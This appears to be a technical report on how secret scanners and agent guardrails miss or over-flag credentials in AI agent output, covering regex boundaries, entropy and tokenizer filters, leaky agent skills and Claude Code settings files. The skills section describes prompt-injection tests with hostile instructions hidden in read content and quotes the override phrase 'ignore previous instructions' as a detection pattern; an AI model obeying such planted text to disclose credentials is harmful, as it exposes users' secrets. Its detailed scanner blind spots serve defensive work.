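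Final hyphens did not cause Gitleaks to miss keys, but its detection rate fell to 33% when a key was the bare argument of a function call, as in `f(KEY)`. Gitleaks normally recognised nine of the ten key types. In this context it missed every key of six of those types: AWS, Google Cloud, npm, Stripe, SendGrid and JSON Web Tokens. Its detection of the two types of GitHub token and the Slack bot token was unaffected.

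The six affected rules all ended with a list of characters that may follow the key. In a separate test, Mishra changed only the character after the key. Gitleaks found the key before a quotation mark, white space, a semicolon, a backtick or the end of a line. It missed the key before a comma, a closing bracket of any kind, an ampersand, a slash, an angle bracket or a question mark. The paper lists the colon as accepted, but the list it quotes from the source code doesn't include it.

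The contributor who noticed the random test failures had suggested replacing `\b` with Gitleaks' shared function for building token rules, which adds this list. That would solve the problem with final hyphens, but the rule would then miss a key followed by a comma.

Gitleaks 8.21.2 was almost two years old when Mishra tested it. The change log for the Gitleaks package in the Linux distribution openSUSE (2025) lists "fix(aws): detect token in url" under the next version, from December 2024, so the developers seem to have fixed at least part of the problem for AWS keys. In January 2025 they simplified the ending that many rules share.

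The list changed little. The rules in keyclaw include one that Gitleaks added in version 8.30.0, in November 2025. By then the list had lost a stray vertical bar and gained the codes `\n` and `\r`. The Anthropic rule in keyclaw still does not match a key followed by a comma, closing bracket or ampersand.

Older versions of the list also remain in other tools, for example in Semgrep's *sendinblue-api-token*. Aikido, which develops Betterleaks, advertises that old Gitleaks configurations work in Betterleaks unchanged. A team that keeps its own rule file when it switches to Betterleaks will therefore keep the list too.

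### The same patterns in agent output

The table below applies two patterns to places where an agent might print a key. One pattern has `\b` at both ends. The other, the Anthropic rule, has `\b` at the start and the newer list at the end. The results are deduced from the patterns, not tested. They assume that the scanner reads the text exactly as stored and that the key starts and ends with a letter or digit.

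| Where the key is | Text around it | `\b` at both ends | `\b` in front, list behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSON value | `"KEY"` | found | found |
| Quoted string in a command, stored as JSON | `\"KEY\"` | found | missed |
| On its own line in a tool result, stored as JSON | `\nKEY\n` | missed | missed |
| Web address with another parameter | `?key=KEY&page=2` | found | missed |
| Web address encoded inside another one | `key%3DKEY` | missed | missed |
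| Markdown link | `(https://example.com/?key=KEY)` | found | missed |
| Markdown italics | `_KEY_` | missed | missed |
| End of a sentence | `The key is KEY.` | found | missed |

A key on its own line is probably the most important case for agents. When an agent runs a command that prints a token, its software may store the result as JSON, which writes a line break as a backslash and the letter n. Both patterns then fail because there is no word boundary between the n and the token. They also fail when the token follows `%3D`, the code for an equals sign in a web address, because that code ends in a letter.

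A scanner can avoid the JSON problems by decoding the text before it applies the rules. Decoding turns an escaped line break into a real one and removes the backslash before a quotation mark. According to openSUSE, Gitleaks has been able to decode percent codes in web addresses since version 8.26.0. Decoding doesn't help when a full stop or a closing bracket follows the key, so the rule has to change to handle those cases.

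### TruffleHog and keys that come in pairs

TruffleHog found the keys it recognised regardless of context, including which character came next. But it recognised only six of the ten types when each key appeared alone. It detected 0% of AWS identifiers on their own and 100% when the secret half of the key pair was nearby. Across all the keys in this part of the study, its detection rate rose from 66.7% for single keys to 82.8% in a realistic settings file.

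Requiring both parts makes sense in source code, because neither gives access without the other. In agent output, the two parts may end up in different messages, and a detector that requires both but checks each message separately would then miss them. Gitleaks has had a similar option since version 8.28.0. A rule can be set to fire only if another rule also matches within a given number of lines.

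### False alerts and why there is no ranking

Mishra also ran the scanners on 292,527 lines of code from four Python projects: requests, flask, redis-py and Autopilot itself. TruffleHog ran without live validation. The totals for all four projects are calculated from the published rates.

| Scanner | Alerts per 1,000 lines | Alerts in all four projects | Alerts without Autopilot's code |
|---|---|---|---|
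| GitHub Autopilot | 0.034 | 10 | 10 |
| Gitleaks | 0.208 | about 61 | 12 |
| TruffleHog | 0.233 | about 68 | 27 |

Most of Autopilot's advantage comes from the scan of its own code, which contains many imitation keys in its rules and tests. Autopilot has path exceptions written for them. In the other three projects, Autopilot and Gitleaks are nearly equal. All ten of Autopilot's alerts were false. Six came from a sample database address in documentation, three from passwords in example code and one from a list of permitted characters. In its section on repairs, the paper reports 67 alerts for Autopilot on the same code without explaining the difference. Mishra may have run that test without the path exceptions.

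The ranking reversed on 700 harmless lines that Mishra assembled for another test. Autopilot raised 17 false alerts, and the other two scanners raised none. These lines included many random-looking strings, which trigger Autopilot's entropy fallback. So even the ranking of the scanners depends on which harmless text the tester chooses, and neither collection resembles an agent's transcripts.

The same test included 400 generated keys, 40 for each of the ten types. Autopilot found all of them and TruffleHog found 60%. Gitleaks found 80% of one set and 90% of another that had more realistic JSON Web Tokens. In the first set, it correctly rejected tokens whose contents were just random characters.

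Mishra does not rank the scanners on these results. Within each type, a scanner found either all 40 keys or none, so the test has ten independent results per scanner, not 400, and generating more keys of the same types wouldn't add any. Autopilot and TruffleHog differed on four types, each time in Autopilot's favour. If chance alone decided each of these, the probability of all four favouring the same scanner would be 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125, above the usual 0.05 limit for statistical significance. To get below that limit, the scanners would have to differ on at least six types, all in the same direction.

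The findings about individual rules don't depend on this comparison. Anyone can confirm the hyphen problem or the missing comma by reading the regular expression and trying one key. The frequencies are less certain, because they are based on the assumption that issuers choose the last character at random.

### Keeping rules up to date

A rule set needs regular maintenance because new services appear and existing ones change their key formats. According to openSUSE's change log, Gitleaks added a rule for Anthropic keys only in July 2025, and one for Amazon Bedrock keys that November. In the year before, its developers had added new formats for OpenAI, Sentry, Heroku and GitLab credentials. Until a key format has its own rule, a scanner can catch it only through a generic rule or an entropy check.

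A scanner can check for too many formats. The user who quoted the long AWS rule wanted GitLab to copy it, because GitLab's own rule recognised only AKIA. Gitleaks later removed several of the other prefixes, since they identify things such as users and roles and don't grant access. It also stopped reporting Stripe's publishable keys, which are meant to appear in web pages.

Maintainers also add exceptions for well-known harmless keys. An older *gitleaks config* exempts the AWS identifier AKIAIOSFODNN7EXAMPLE. In Gitleaks' *Add example AWS access keys to allowlist*, a user asked to exempt another AWS documentation key that had raised an alert. Exempting one exact string is safer than exempting every candidate that contains "example", because a real key could contain that word or appear next to it.

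Rules can also become unnecessary. GitGuardian changed its check for LINE Notify tokens because the service had closed. If a service still exists, keys in an old format may work long after the issuer introduces a new format, and an agent can find them in old configuration files. The old rule should therefore stay until the issuer stops accepting those keys.

Prefixes can also overlap. GitLab's guide lists "sk_live_" as the prefix of secret keys for Stripe, a payment service, and the older Gitleaks rules list the same prefix for Picatic, a ticketing service. If the rule for the shorter key runs first and has no boundary at its end, it can match the beginning of the longer key. The alert then names the wrong company, and live validation sends the key to the wrong service, which rejects it. A redactor that acts on the first match might leave the end of the key in the text. Exact lengths and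 boundaries prevent some of these errors, but where they don't, the more specific rule should run first.

Each of these changes can break a rule that worked before. A July 2024 change to GitLab's *gitleaks.toml* (2024) was titled "Fix broken regular expressions causing false negatives". GitLab now tests its rules on generated code in five languages and three configuration formats, and accepts only those with a precision of at least 70%. Pkg.go.dev's *utils* (2025) documents a function, available in Gitleaks since version 8.21.3, that places a test key in several sample texts.

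Random test keys do not reliably reveal a problem like the final hyphen. Each key has a 1 in 64 chance of ending in a hyphen, so it takes about 190 keys to have a 95% chance of including one that does. A developer who sees the test fail once may also simply run it again. A test that ends one key in each permitted character needs only 64 keys and finds the problem every time. The same approach works for the surrounding text, with one sample for each character that an agent is likely to print before or after a key.

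## Entropy: a character-randomness filter and a tokenizer filter on the same candidates

Many scanners add an entropy check for keys without a fixed format. Some use it to raise an alert when no rule matches, as the fallback in GitHub Autopilot does. Others use it to discard candidates picked out by a generic rule. Zach Rice, the founder of Gitleaks, has proposed replacing Shannon entropy with a measure based on a language model's tokenizer, and in 2026 he compared the two on the same candidates.

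### Computing the entropy of a string

The Shannon entropy of a string is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where the sum runs over the different characters in the string, and p is the share of the string that each one makes up. Take "e2aa9ae57d893a1", one of the secrets in Rice's test. It has 15 characters: four a's, two e's, two 9's and seven characters that occur once. The a's contribute 0.508 bits, the e's and 9's 0.388 each, and the other seven 0.260 each, which adds up to 3.107 bits per character.

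Rice gives 3.125 for this string. Adding a second copy of one of the seven characters that appear only once would produce a 16-character string with exactly that score, so the published version is probably missing a character.

The formula does not depend on the order of the characters. The dummy text "ThisIsAReallyLongString" scores 4.09 bits however its letters are arranged. The lower-case alphabet, written from a to z, scores log₂ 26 = 4.70 bits, more than a random 32-character key usually scores. Entropy in this sense also has little to do with how hard a password is to guess.

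### Length limits the score

A string of n characters scores highest when no character repeats. Each character then has p = 1/n, and the formula gives log₂ n. To reach a threshold of T bits, a string therefore needs at least 2^T characters. For 4.5 bits that is 22.6, so a scanner with this threshold cannot flag a string of 22 characters or fewer, however random it is.

Random keys normally score below the maximum because some characters repeat by chance. The averages below assume that all 64 base64 characters are equally likely.

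| Length | Highest possible entropy | Average for random base64 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4.00 | 3.78 |
| 24 | 4.58 | 4.25 |
| 32 | 5.00 | 4.56 |
| 40 | 5.32 | 4.78 |

A 4.5-bit entropy threshold misses about 95% of random 24-character base64 keys, because a key of that length exceeds 4.5 bits only if all its characters differ or exactly one of them occurs twice. The threshold catches most random 32-character keys.

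The size of the alphabet sets a second limit. Hexadecimal text has only 16 different characters, so its entropy can't exceed 4 bits per character at any length. A random 32-digit key, the format Datadog uses, averages 3.61 bits.

### Thresholds in three scanners

Because of this limit, some scanners use a lower threshold for hexadecimal strings than for base64. Yelp's scanner detect-secrets defaults to 4.5 for base64 and 3.0 for hexadecimal, according to its help text. TruffleHog originally used the same thresholds. It applied them to every run of more than 20 base64 or hexadecimal characters, according to an old description on Kali Linux Tutorials, but base64 strings of 21 or 22 characters could not reach 4.5.

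TruffleHog changed its approach in version 3, which relies on detectors for particular services and on live validation. *Introducing TruffleHog v3* (Ayrey, 2022) presents this version as a replacement for the original "research tool".

Gitleaks uses an entropy threshold of 3.5 bits per character for generic secrets. The regular expression in its generic rule accepts values of 10 to 150 letters, digits, underscores, dots, equals signs and hyphens, but a string needs at least 12 characters to reach 3.5 bits. Gitleaks therefore discards every 10- and 11-character value that the expression accepts.

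Yelp (2018), which developed one of these tools, warned that entropy would miss "inherently bad passwords" because the measure relies on a secret being partly random. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, who developed a detector called KeySentinel, blame regular expressions and entropy checks for both the low recall and the many false positives of current tools.

### Random strings that grant no access

Lowering the threshold catches more keys, but also more harmless identifiers, which are abundant in agent output. A coding agent that looks through a project's history prints commit hashes, which are usually 40 hexadecimal digits and average 3.70 bits. That exceeds the thresholds of 3.0 in detect-secrets for hexadecimal strings and 3.5 in Gitleaks. Databases and web services label records with UUIDs, which are 32 hexadecimal digits in five groups separated by hyphens and also average about 3.7 bits.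 Agent software also labels each tool call so that it can match the result to the request, often using a short prefix followed by random letters and digits.

Scanner developers have dealt with such identifiers mostly by adding exceptions. TruffleHog's old documentation included a sample exception for the commit hashes Git records when someone copies a change from one branch to another. detect-secrets began ignoring UUIDs in its base64 check, according to its change log on Safety CLI. But a UUID can't score more than 4.06 bits, so this helps only users who set the base64 threshold well below the default of 4.5.

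The same release made the entropy checks skip any line containing "id". In source code, this removes many false alerts and misses few secrets, because a line usually holds one value. But agent transcripts often store a whole message as one line of JSON, which includes both the message's identifier and everything the tool returned. A scanner that applied this rule unchanged would skip the entropy check on almost the entire transcript.

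According to GitGuardian's *Generic high entropy secret*, the detector considers a random-looking value only if its variable name contains "secret", "token", "api key", "credential" or "auth", so a commit hash in a list of changes raises no alert. Harmless values can still pass this name check, because "author" contains "auth" and many web services return a "next page token" that only marks a position in a list of results. GitGuardian applies further checks, which may remove these cases.

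A language model can also check how the program uses the value, though this takes more compute. GitHub added such a step to its scanner, and its *Making secret scanning more trustworthy* reports a 75.76% drop in confirmed false positives. It lists random UUIDs among the false alarms that the surrounding code helps to identify. A tool result in an agent's transcript may not include such code, for example when a command prints a bare list of values.

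### Entropy checks in guardrails for agents

Guardrails are programs that check a language model's input and output, and several include a secret detector. Some of these detectors reuse a repository scanner. Guardrails AI's *Secrets Present* runs detect-secrets, and Bifrost's *Secrets Detection* runs the default rules of Gitleaks 8.30.1. Unless their developers have changed the scanner's settings, the limits described above also apply to agent output.

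Others combine a list of known formats with their own entropy check. TrueFoundry's *Secrets Detection* can look for known formats and "generic high-entropy strings" in model output and in the text before and after a tool call. Fiddler AI tries about 42 known formats first, then uses Shannon entropy on whatever is left and labels the result "Possible Secret", so a reviewer can treat these less reliable alerts differently. By contrast, Grafana redacts agents' text by key format, and in tool arguments it also looks for assignments such as `PASSWORD=`.

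ByteChef's *Secret Keys* documents a guardrail in a workflow automation platform and gives the exact thresholds. The guardrail can block text or replace each match with a placeholder. It detects fixed formats such as GitHub tokens, prefixes from a list, high-entropy strings and, at the strictest level, assignments such as `password=` followed by at least 16 characters. A string must pass three tests to count as high-entropy, the third of which is based on how many character classes it contains (lower-case letters, capitals, digits and symbols).

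| Level | Minimum length | Minimum entropy | Minimum character classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 10 | 3.0 | 2 |
| Balanced (default) | 10 | 3.8 | 3 |
| Permissive | 30 | 4.0 | 2 |

At the Balanced level, the minimum length has no effect because a string needs 14 characters to reach 3.8 bits. The next table shows the results for typical strings at each of the three levels. These results come from calculation, not from running the software.

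| String | Average entropy | Strict | Balanced | Permissive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit hash, 40 hexadecimal digits | 3.70 | flagged | ignored | ignored |
| UUID | about 3.7 | flagged | sometimes flagged | rarely flagged |
| Tool-call identifier: "call_" and 24 random letters and digits | about 4.4 | flagged | flagged | ignored |
| Key of 24 random letters and digits | 4.24 | flagged | flagged | ignored |
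| Key of 40 random letters and digits | 4.76 | flagged | flagged | flagged |

The Balanced level does not flag commit hashes because they have only two character classes and too little entropy. No level distinguishes the tool-call identifier from the 24-character key. ByteChef recommends Permissive for text that legitimately contains long random identifiers, but that setting misses every unrecognised key shorter than 30 characters. n8n, another automation platform, offers a secret-key check with the same three level names.

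The prefix list may cause false alerts at every level. It includes "api-", "key-" and "token-", with no documented minimum length for the text that follows. If there is no minimum, ordinary terms such as "api-reference" and "token-based" would match.

ByteChef also warns that its entropy check splits a string at a slash or plus sign, both of which belong to the base64 alphabet. If AWS secrets are random over that alphabet, about 72% of the 40-character secrets contain at least one of these characters (1 − (62/64)⁴⁰), and the pieces may be too short to flag. A separate rule catches an AWS secret only if it is in quotation marks shortly after the word "aws". Users can also tell the guardrail to skip code blocks in certain languages. If they skip Python, the guardrail misses a key in a Python block that the agent writes.

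Web addresses raise a similar problem, since many contain random identifiers for documents or images. Langflow, a tool for building agents, does not treat the path in a web address as a secret just because it looks random. It still checks the entropy of the part after the question mark, where programs often put keys, and looks for known secret formats in the path. It would miss an unlabelled access token in the path of a private sharing link.

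### Token efficiency

Rice's *Rare Not Random* argues that scanners should look for rare strings rather than random ones. Entropy depends only on how varied the characters are, so it often can't distinguish a key from a long variable name. A tokenizer can, because it encodes which character sequences are common.

A tokenizer splits text into tokens, the units a language model reads. Byte-pair encoding, the usual way to build a tokenizer, starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the most common pair of neighbouring units in a large body of text. After many merges, a frequent word such as "password" has its own token. A random key contains few sequences that were frequent in that text, so the tokenizer splits it into many short tokens.

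Rice divides the length of a string by its number of tokens:

token efficiency = characters / tokens

A low efficiency, measured in characters per token, suggests a secret. OpenAI's cl100k_base tokenizer, used for the comparison, splits the made-up GitHub token "ghp_xK7mP9qL2wR5nT3vJ8fY" into 22 tokens for 24 characters, an efficiency of 1.1. "lookingatcomputer" has 17 characters and three tokens, so its efficiency is 5.7. Rice gives 3.7 for "Hello World", based on three tokens, but the post lists only two, which would make the efficiency 5.5.

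The tokenizer filter helps most with short strings, because short random strings can pass the same efficiency cutoff as long ones. The password "mcjrx4" has six different characters, so its entropy is log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits, the maximum for its length but far below the 3.5 cutoff. The tokenizer splits it into four tokens, an efficiency of 1.5 characters per token. The longer string "e2aa9ae57d893a1" has the same efficiency, with 15 characters in ten tokens.

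A GitHub user, DmitriyAlergant, suggested the tokenizer filter to the Gitleaks project. In Rice's test, computing token efficiency took 11.75 microseconds per string, compared with 4.55 microseconds for entropy. Rice considers the difference negligible because the regular expressions take up most of a scanner's time.

### Both filters on CredData

Rice compared the filters on CredData, a collection of strings from real code repositories that engineers at Samsung have labelled as secrets or harmless. Rice extracted every labelled value and applied each filter to it, so the filters only had to select from these candidates, not find them in running text. The entropy filter kept candidates with 3.5 bits or more, and the token-efficiency filter kept those that scored below 2.5.

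Rice also tried both filters with a word filter, a kind of exclusion list that discards any candidate containing more than one ordinary word of four or more letters. In the table, the numbers marked "about" are calculated from Rice's percentages.

| Filter | Precision | Recall | Secrets discarded | Harmless strings kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 21.1% | 70.4% | about 3,200 | about 28,300 |
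| Token efficiency | 57.3% | 98.6% | 149 | 7,894 |
| Entropy and word filter | 76.6% | 67.1% | about 3,500 | about 2,200 |
| Token efficiency and word filter | 80.4% | 95.8% | 457 | 2,508 |

On its own, entropy may have been hardly better than no filter. Rice doesn't state how many harmless strings the comparison included, but a later test on the same collection included 43,603. If the number was similar here, entropy kept about 65% of the harmless strings and 70% of the secrets. According to the description of Rice's charts, secrets tended to have lower entropy than harmless strings. Length probably explains much of this, since passwords are often short, while a long file path or function name easily scores above 3.5 bits.

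The word filter removed about 26,000 of entropy's 28,300 false positives, so most of them must have contained ordinary words. With the word filter added, entropy kept slightly fewer harmless strings than token efficiency did. The remaining difference was almost entirely in recall, because entropy had already discarded about 3,200 secrets that the word filter couldn't recover. A team that can't add a tokenizer to its scanner could still avoid most of the false alerts with a word list, but it would have to lower the entropy threshold to recover short secrets.

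The comparison favours token efficiency in one respect, because Rice chose its cutoff of 2.5 after looking at how the values were distributed in CredData, and then measured precision and recall on the same data. The entropy cutoff of 3.5 came from Gitleaks, and Rice did not report results for other entropy cutoffs. A lower one would have raised recall but also let in more harmless strings, so a better cutoff alone probably would not have closed the gap in precision.

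Some of the secrets that entropy discarded would never have reached the filter in Gitleaks. Rice gives "mcjrx4" and "U@kkf8fo!!" as examples of passwords that token efficiency can save. The generic rule in Gitleaks would miss the first because it requires at least ten characters, and its character class lacks the "@" and "!" in the second. Rice points out the missing characters and suggests that a scanner with a better filter could use a looser regular expression. That would catch more passwords, but also new candidates, such as email addresses, that the comparison may not represent.

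Rice, who wrote the post, also has an interest in the result as the lead developer of Betterleaks and an employee of Aikido, which sponsors the tool. The code for the comparison is public, so others can check it.

### Token efficiency inside Betterleaks

Rice then ran the whole Betterleaks scanner on CredData, so that the rules had to find the candidates first. All three versions below used the same improved rules.

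| Filters | Secrets found | Secrets missed | False positives | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 8,498 | 3,876 | 1,041 | 89.1% | 68.7% | 0.776 |
| Token efficiency | 10,843 | 1,531 | 1,722 | 86.3% | 87.6% | 0.870 |
| Token efficiency and a low entropy threshold | 10,796 | 1,578 | 1,031 | 91.3% | 87.2% | 0.892 |

Token efficiency again raised recall a lot. The best version still kept an entropy threshold of 2.73 bits for the generic rule, low enough for a seven-character string to pass. This filter removed 691 false positives but also 47 secrets. According to the post, the entropy version had about 80 more false positives than the best one, but by these counts the difference was 10.

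For anyone choosing a tool, the whole scanner's recall of about 87% is more relevant than the 98.6%, which was measured on candidates that had already been extracted. Rice's *Introducing Betterleaks, an open source secrets scanner by the author of Gitleaks* advertises the 98.6% without explaining this, and Help Net Security's *Betterleaks* repeats it the same way. Neither mentions that the filter's precision in that test was 57.3%.

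The scanner results are also uncertain. Rice could not get CredData's own scoring script to work and had Claude write a new one. Rice also removed duplicates, suspected that some labels were wrong, and estimated that F1 could be off by ±0.05. That margin is larger than the gap between Betterleaks and the 0.85 that Samsung claims for its own scanner, CredSweeper, on CredData, so the data don't show which of the two is better. The 0.116 gap between the best version and the entropy version is larger than the margin, and the same mislabelled strings would affect both versions.

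Precision here also depends on the base rate. Betterleaks has a precision of 91% on CredData, where secrets make up 22% of the labelled strings. If they made up 1% and its error rates stayed the same, its precision would be about 27%.

### Identifiers and passwords that defeat both filters

Commit hashes are the clearest example, because a tokenizer has no long tokens for most sequences of hexadecimal digits and so splits a hash into short pieces, as it does a key. "e2aa9ae57d893a1" is a secret in CredData, but nothing in the string distinguishes it from a shortened commit hash, and its token efficiency of 1.5 would be equally typical of one. UUIDs and tool-call identifiers have the same problem. The Betterleaks project description, in a copy on Ecosyste.ms, describes the filter only as removing "natural language false positives". An agent's detector still needs exceptions or context to handle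 random identifiers.

The tokenizer's vocabulary also favors English. It splits "szczęście", a common Polish word for luck or happiness, into four tokens. The word has nine letters, so its efficiency is 2.25 letters per token, which is on the secret side of the cutoff. Betterleaks still discards it, but only because the code counts bytes instead of letters. The two accented letters take two bytes each, which brings the word to 11 bytes and its efficiency to 2.75. Other Polish words may still be flagged as secrets, so an agent that works in Polish could produce false alerts that would not show up in a test on mostly English code.

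Betterleaks also applies a stricter word filter than the one in the comparison. Its code works in this order:

1. If the candidate has fewer than 20 characters and contains a line break, the code removes the break.
2. If the candidate contains a listed word of five or more letters, the code discards it.
3. Otherwise, the code discards it if its token efficiency is 2.5 or more. For a candidate of fewer than 12 characters that contains a listed word of three or more letters, the cutoff is 2.1.

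One word is therefore enough to discard a candidate, even if 20 random characters follow it. A password such as "password123" fails at the second step. Rice acknowledges that token efficiency does badly on both "password123" and "chibearsfan123" because they are close to natural language.

Entropy gives mixed results on these two. "password123" scores 3.28 bits, so Gitleaks' threshold would discard it as well. "chibearsfan123" scores 3.66 and would pass because it is three characters longer and only one letter repeats. The well-known passphrase "correct-horse-battery-staple", made from random words, scores 3.49 and just misses the threshold. Betterleaks would also discard it because of its words.

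Adjusting the cutoffs would not solve this, because a password made of ordinary words looks like the harmless text that both filters are meant to remove. A detector can recognise such a password only from the text next to it, such as the word "password" or a command that takes one.

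## Dictionaries: 17,022 agent skills and passwords saved from shell commands

Detectors use word lists to spot suspicious text beside a string, to discard candidates that contain a harmless word, and to recognise wallet recovery phrases.

### Keywords in agent skills

An agent skill is a package of files for teaching an agent a new task. It contains instructions in plain language, usually in a file called SKILL.md, and often scripts for the agent to run. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* covers a random sample of 17,022 skills from SkillsMP, a marketplace that had 170,226 in February 2026. The researchers looked for skills that expose a developer's or user's credential to someone who doesn't need it for the skill's stated purpose.

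The first step was a dictionary covering nine kinds of credential. Some entries were key prefixes such as "ghp_". Others were words or code fragments that tend to appear near a credential, including "token", "secret", "Authorization: Bearer", "postgres://" and Python and JavaScript expressions for reading environment variables. Keywords appeared in 8,679 skills. They were in the instructions of 4,127 skills and the code of 6,893, with 2,341 skills having them in both.

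| Step | Skills left | Share of the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 17,022 | |
| Keyword in the instructions or code | 8,679 | 51% |
| Sentence and code analysis | 3,156 | 36% |
| Signs of a leak in a sandbox | 1,427 | 45% |
| Leak confirmed by reviewers | 520 | 36% |

A keyword alone is weak evidence, since almost any skill that uses an online service has a sentence like "you will need an API key". For the instructions, the researchers therefore looked at a window of three sentences around each keyword. They kept the skill if a window contained one of these:

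- a credential word together with a verb such as "send", "store", "embed", "log" or "post"
- a phrase typical of prompt injection (text that tries to take control of an agent), such as "ignore previous instructions"
- a phrase that coaxes someone into giving up a credential, such as "to continue, paste your API key here"

This left 309 of the 4,127 skills. The researchers say that a window of two sentences would miss a verb in a neighbouring sentence and that a larger window than the one they used would bring in unrelated verbs, but they give no figures for other window sizes.

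The verb test is better suited to studying how skills handle credentials than to finding secrets in text. "Store your API key in the .env file" passes the test, although it is reasonable advice and contains no secret. "The admin password is winter2024" does contain a secret but fails unless one of the verbs appears nearby.

For the code, the researchers first discarded matches in comments and placeholders. They then parsed each file and kept a match only if the program passed it directly to a function that sends data over a network, prints or logs it, or writes it to a file. That left 2,958 of the 6,893 skills. The analysis doesn't follow a value from one variable to another, so it misses a program that copies a secret into `x` and then sends `x`. It works only for Python and JavaScript, so the researchers relied on the keywords for other languages.

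The researchers ran the remaining 3,156 skills with Claude Code and fake credentials in an isolated sandbox. Each skill ran three times on a normal task and three times with a hostile instruction hidden in the content it read. The study kept the 1,427 skills that showed signs of a leak in at least two normal runs or one hostile run. Reviewers then cleared 907 of them because they sent credentials only where their documentation said they would and where the task required it. Of the other 520, the reviewers classed 437 as careless and 83 as malicious. The paper reports that 54 of the 520 leaked nothing while running, which is hard to reconcile with the requirement that each skill show signs of a leak in the sandbox.

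About 6% of the skills with a keyword therefore leaked something. This is a minimum, because the later steps may have discarded real leaks. The figure can't be compared directly with a secret scanner's precision, because many of the leaking skills contain no secret and only mishandle one that the user supplies. Only 107 of the careless skills, about 1.2% of the skills with a keyword, had a credential written into their files.

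Nobody examined the 8,343 skills without a keyword, so we don't know how many leaks the dictionary missed. Ignoring leaks lost at the later steps, the 520 would be about 86% of the total if 1% of those skills leaked something, but only about half if 6% did. If the researchers had read 300 of the excluded skills at random and found no leak, they could have been 95% confident that the rate was below about 1%. They labeled 150 random skills beforehand to refine the dictionary, but they don't report how many leaks in that sample the final version would have missed.

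The paper also claims that 397 of the 520 cases (76.3%) are detectable only by analysing the instructions and the code together. This seems too strong. Only 111 skills passed both the sentence analysis and the code analysis, so at least 286 of the 397 reached the sandbox through only one of them. The reviewers may still have needed both to decide whether a skill was doing something it hadn't declared.

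### Tokens that scripts print

The researchers counted 1,371 issues in the 437 careless skills. In 1,007 of them (73.5%), a skill printed information to the console or exposed it in debug output or a service's response. Developers often add print statements while testing a script and forget to remove them.

On the developer's own computer, such a line shows a token to someone who already has it. In an agent, the output becomes part of the conversation, and anyone who can question the agent can ask for the token. An attacker can also request it through a hostile instruction on a web page. The researchers confirmed this in the sandbox for a Google Workspace skill that printed its access tokens.

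A context dictionary would find both values in that skill's output because the skill prints them as JSON with the labels `access_token` and `refresh_token`. But a line such as `print(token)` prints only the value, without the word "token", so a detector that checks only the console output has to recognise the value by its format or entropy. The researchers recommend that agent software remove recognisable credentials from console output before it reaches the model, but this would still miss unlabelled values that the detector can't recognise in either way.

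### Passwords saved with approved commands

Shell commands provide better context, because the name of a program or option often shows where the password is. Claude Code asks the user before it runs most shell commands. If the user chooses "Yes, and don't ask again", it may save the exact command, including any password, in `.claude/settings.local.json` in the project folder. Claude Code tells Git to ignore this file, but only on that user's computer, so someone who copies the project to another machine can publish the file by accident. iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets* describes how Apiiro searched GitHub for this file in early November 2026.

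Apiiro found 104,185 public copies, of which 1,122 (1.1%) contained at least one secret. News reports give different totals because Apiiro also made a wider count:

| What Apiiro searched | Distinct secrets | Repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Current copies of the local settings file | 1,379 | 1,105 |
| The same, plus older versions, shared settings files and saved agent transcripts | 2,539 | 1,994 |

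The wider count includes the narrower one, so the two totals should not be added together. Cybernews does not explain how the 1,105 repositories it mentions relate to the 1,994, but 1,105 is consistent with the 1,122 files with secrets, since a few repositories hold more than one copy. The summary of InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) gives 1,122 as the number of secrets in the local files and 1,160 as the number of additional secrets from the wider search. However, 1,160 must be added to 1,379, not 1,122, to reach 2,539.

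In 539 of the 1,105 repositories, Claude was a co-author of the commit that changed the file. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code at Anthropic, argued that people must have created the exposed files by hand, because Claude Code excludes the file from Git when creating it. But Infobae's *El asistente de programación de Anthropic dejó contraseñas y claves* (2026) reports that in about 3,000 occurrences GitGuardian checked, every secret was in a rule with the exact form that the permission prompt produces. So the commands probably came from Claude Code, whoever committed the file.

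GitGuardian's total was much higher: 31,088 distinct credentials in 23,276 projects. It counted everything people had pushed to GitHub since January 2025, even if they later removed it. Of these credentials, 5,343 (17%) worked when GitGuardian detected them. Apiiro did not test the credentials it found, so its precision is unknown, although one organisation confirmed that its key had been live. According to Menow's *Claude Code : ce clic pour gagner du temps*, Apiiro classified credentials by format and context, so it would have missed secrets that neither gave away.

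*Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Apiiro found secrets in one in ten settings files larger than 8 KB, but in fewer than one in 500 files below 500 bytes. The file grows with each command that a user permanently approves, so a larger file has had more chances to collect a password. The share was also higher in packages on npm, a public registry for JavaScript software. Lakera's *Your AI coding assistant just shipped your API keys* describes a scanner that the AI security company built to search these packages. The scanner found credentials in 33 of 428 settings files, or 7.7%, according to TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026). A scanner's precision would vary with how common secrets are in the files it searches.

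The 1,122 files also provided a test for two existing scanners, with these results:

| Scanner | Files flagged | Share of the 1,122 |
|---|---|---|
| Gitleaks | 564 | 50% |
| TruffleHog | 643 | 57% |
| At least one of them | 907 | 81% |
| Both | 300 | 27% |

The last two rows are calculated from iTnews's figure of 215 files that neither scanner flagged. Running both scanners was clearly better than running one, but recall for individual secrets may be lower than these shares, because a file counts as flagged even if the scanner finds only one of its three passwords. The denominator is Apiiro's own list, so it leaves out any files whose secrets Apiiro missed.

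### A rule for two commands

Suppose an agent runs this command to query a database:

```
PGPASSWORD=winter2024 psql -h db.example.com -U app
```

`psql`, a program for PostgreSQL databases, reads the password from the environment variable PGPASSWORD. The value "winter2024" has no recognisable format. A generic rule might accept the variable name, but Gitleaks requires 3.5 bits of entropy per character and the value has only 3.12. Betterleaks would probably discard it too, as it does "password123".

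The command `sshpass -p winter2024 ssh root@db.example.com`, which logs in to another computer, is harder for a generic rule to detect because the password follows an option letter, with no variable name or equals sign.

A context rule for both commands could look like this:

```
(?:PGPASSWORD=|sshpass\s+-p\s*)(?:\\?["'])?([^\s"'\\]+)
```

It has three parts:

- `(?:PGPASSWORD=|sshpass\s+-p\s*)` matches the text before the password. `\s` stands for white space, which is optional after `-p`.
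- `(?:\\?["'])?` allows a quotation mark, with or without the backslash that JSON adds before double quotation marks.
- `([^\s"'\\]+)` captures everything up to the next white space, quotation mark or backslash.

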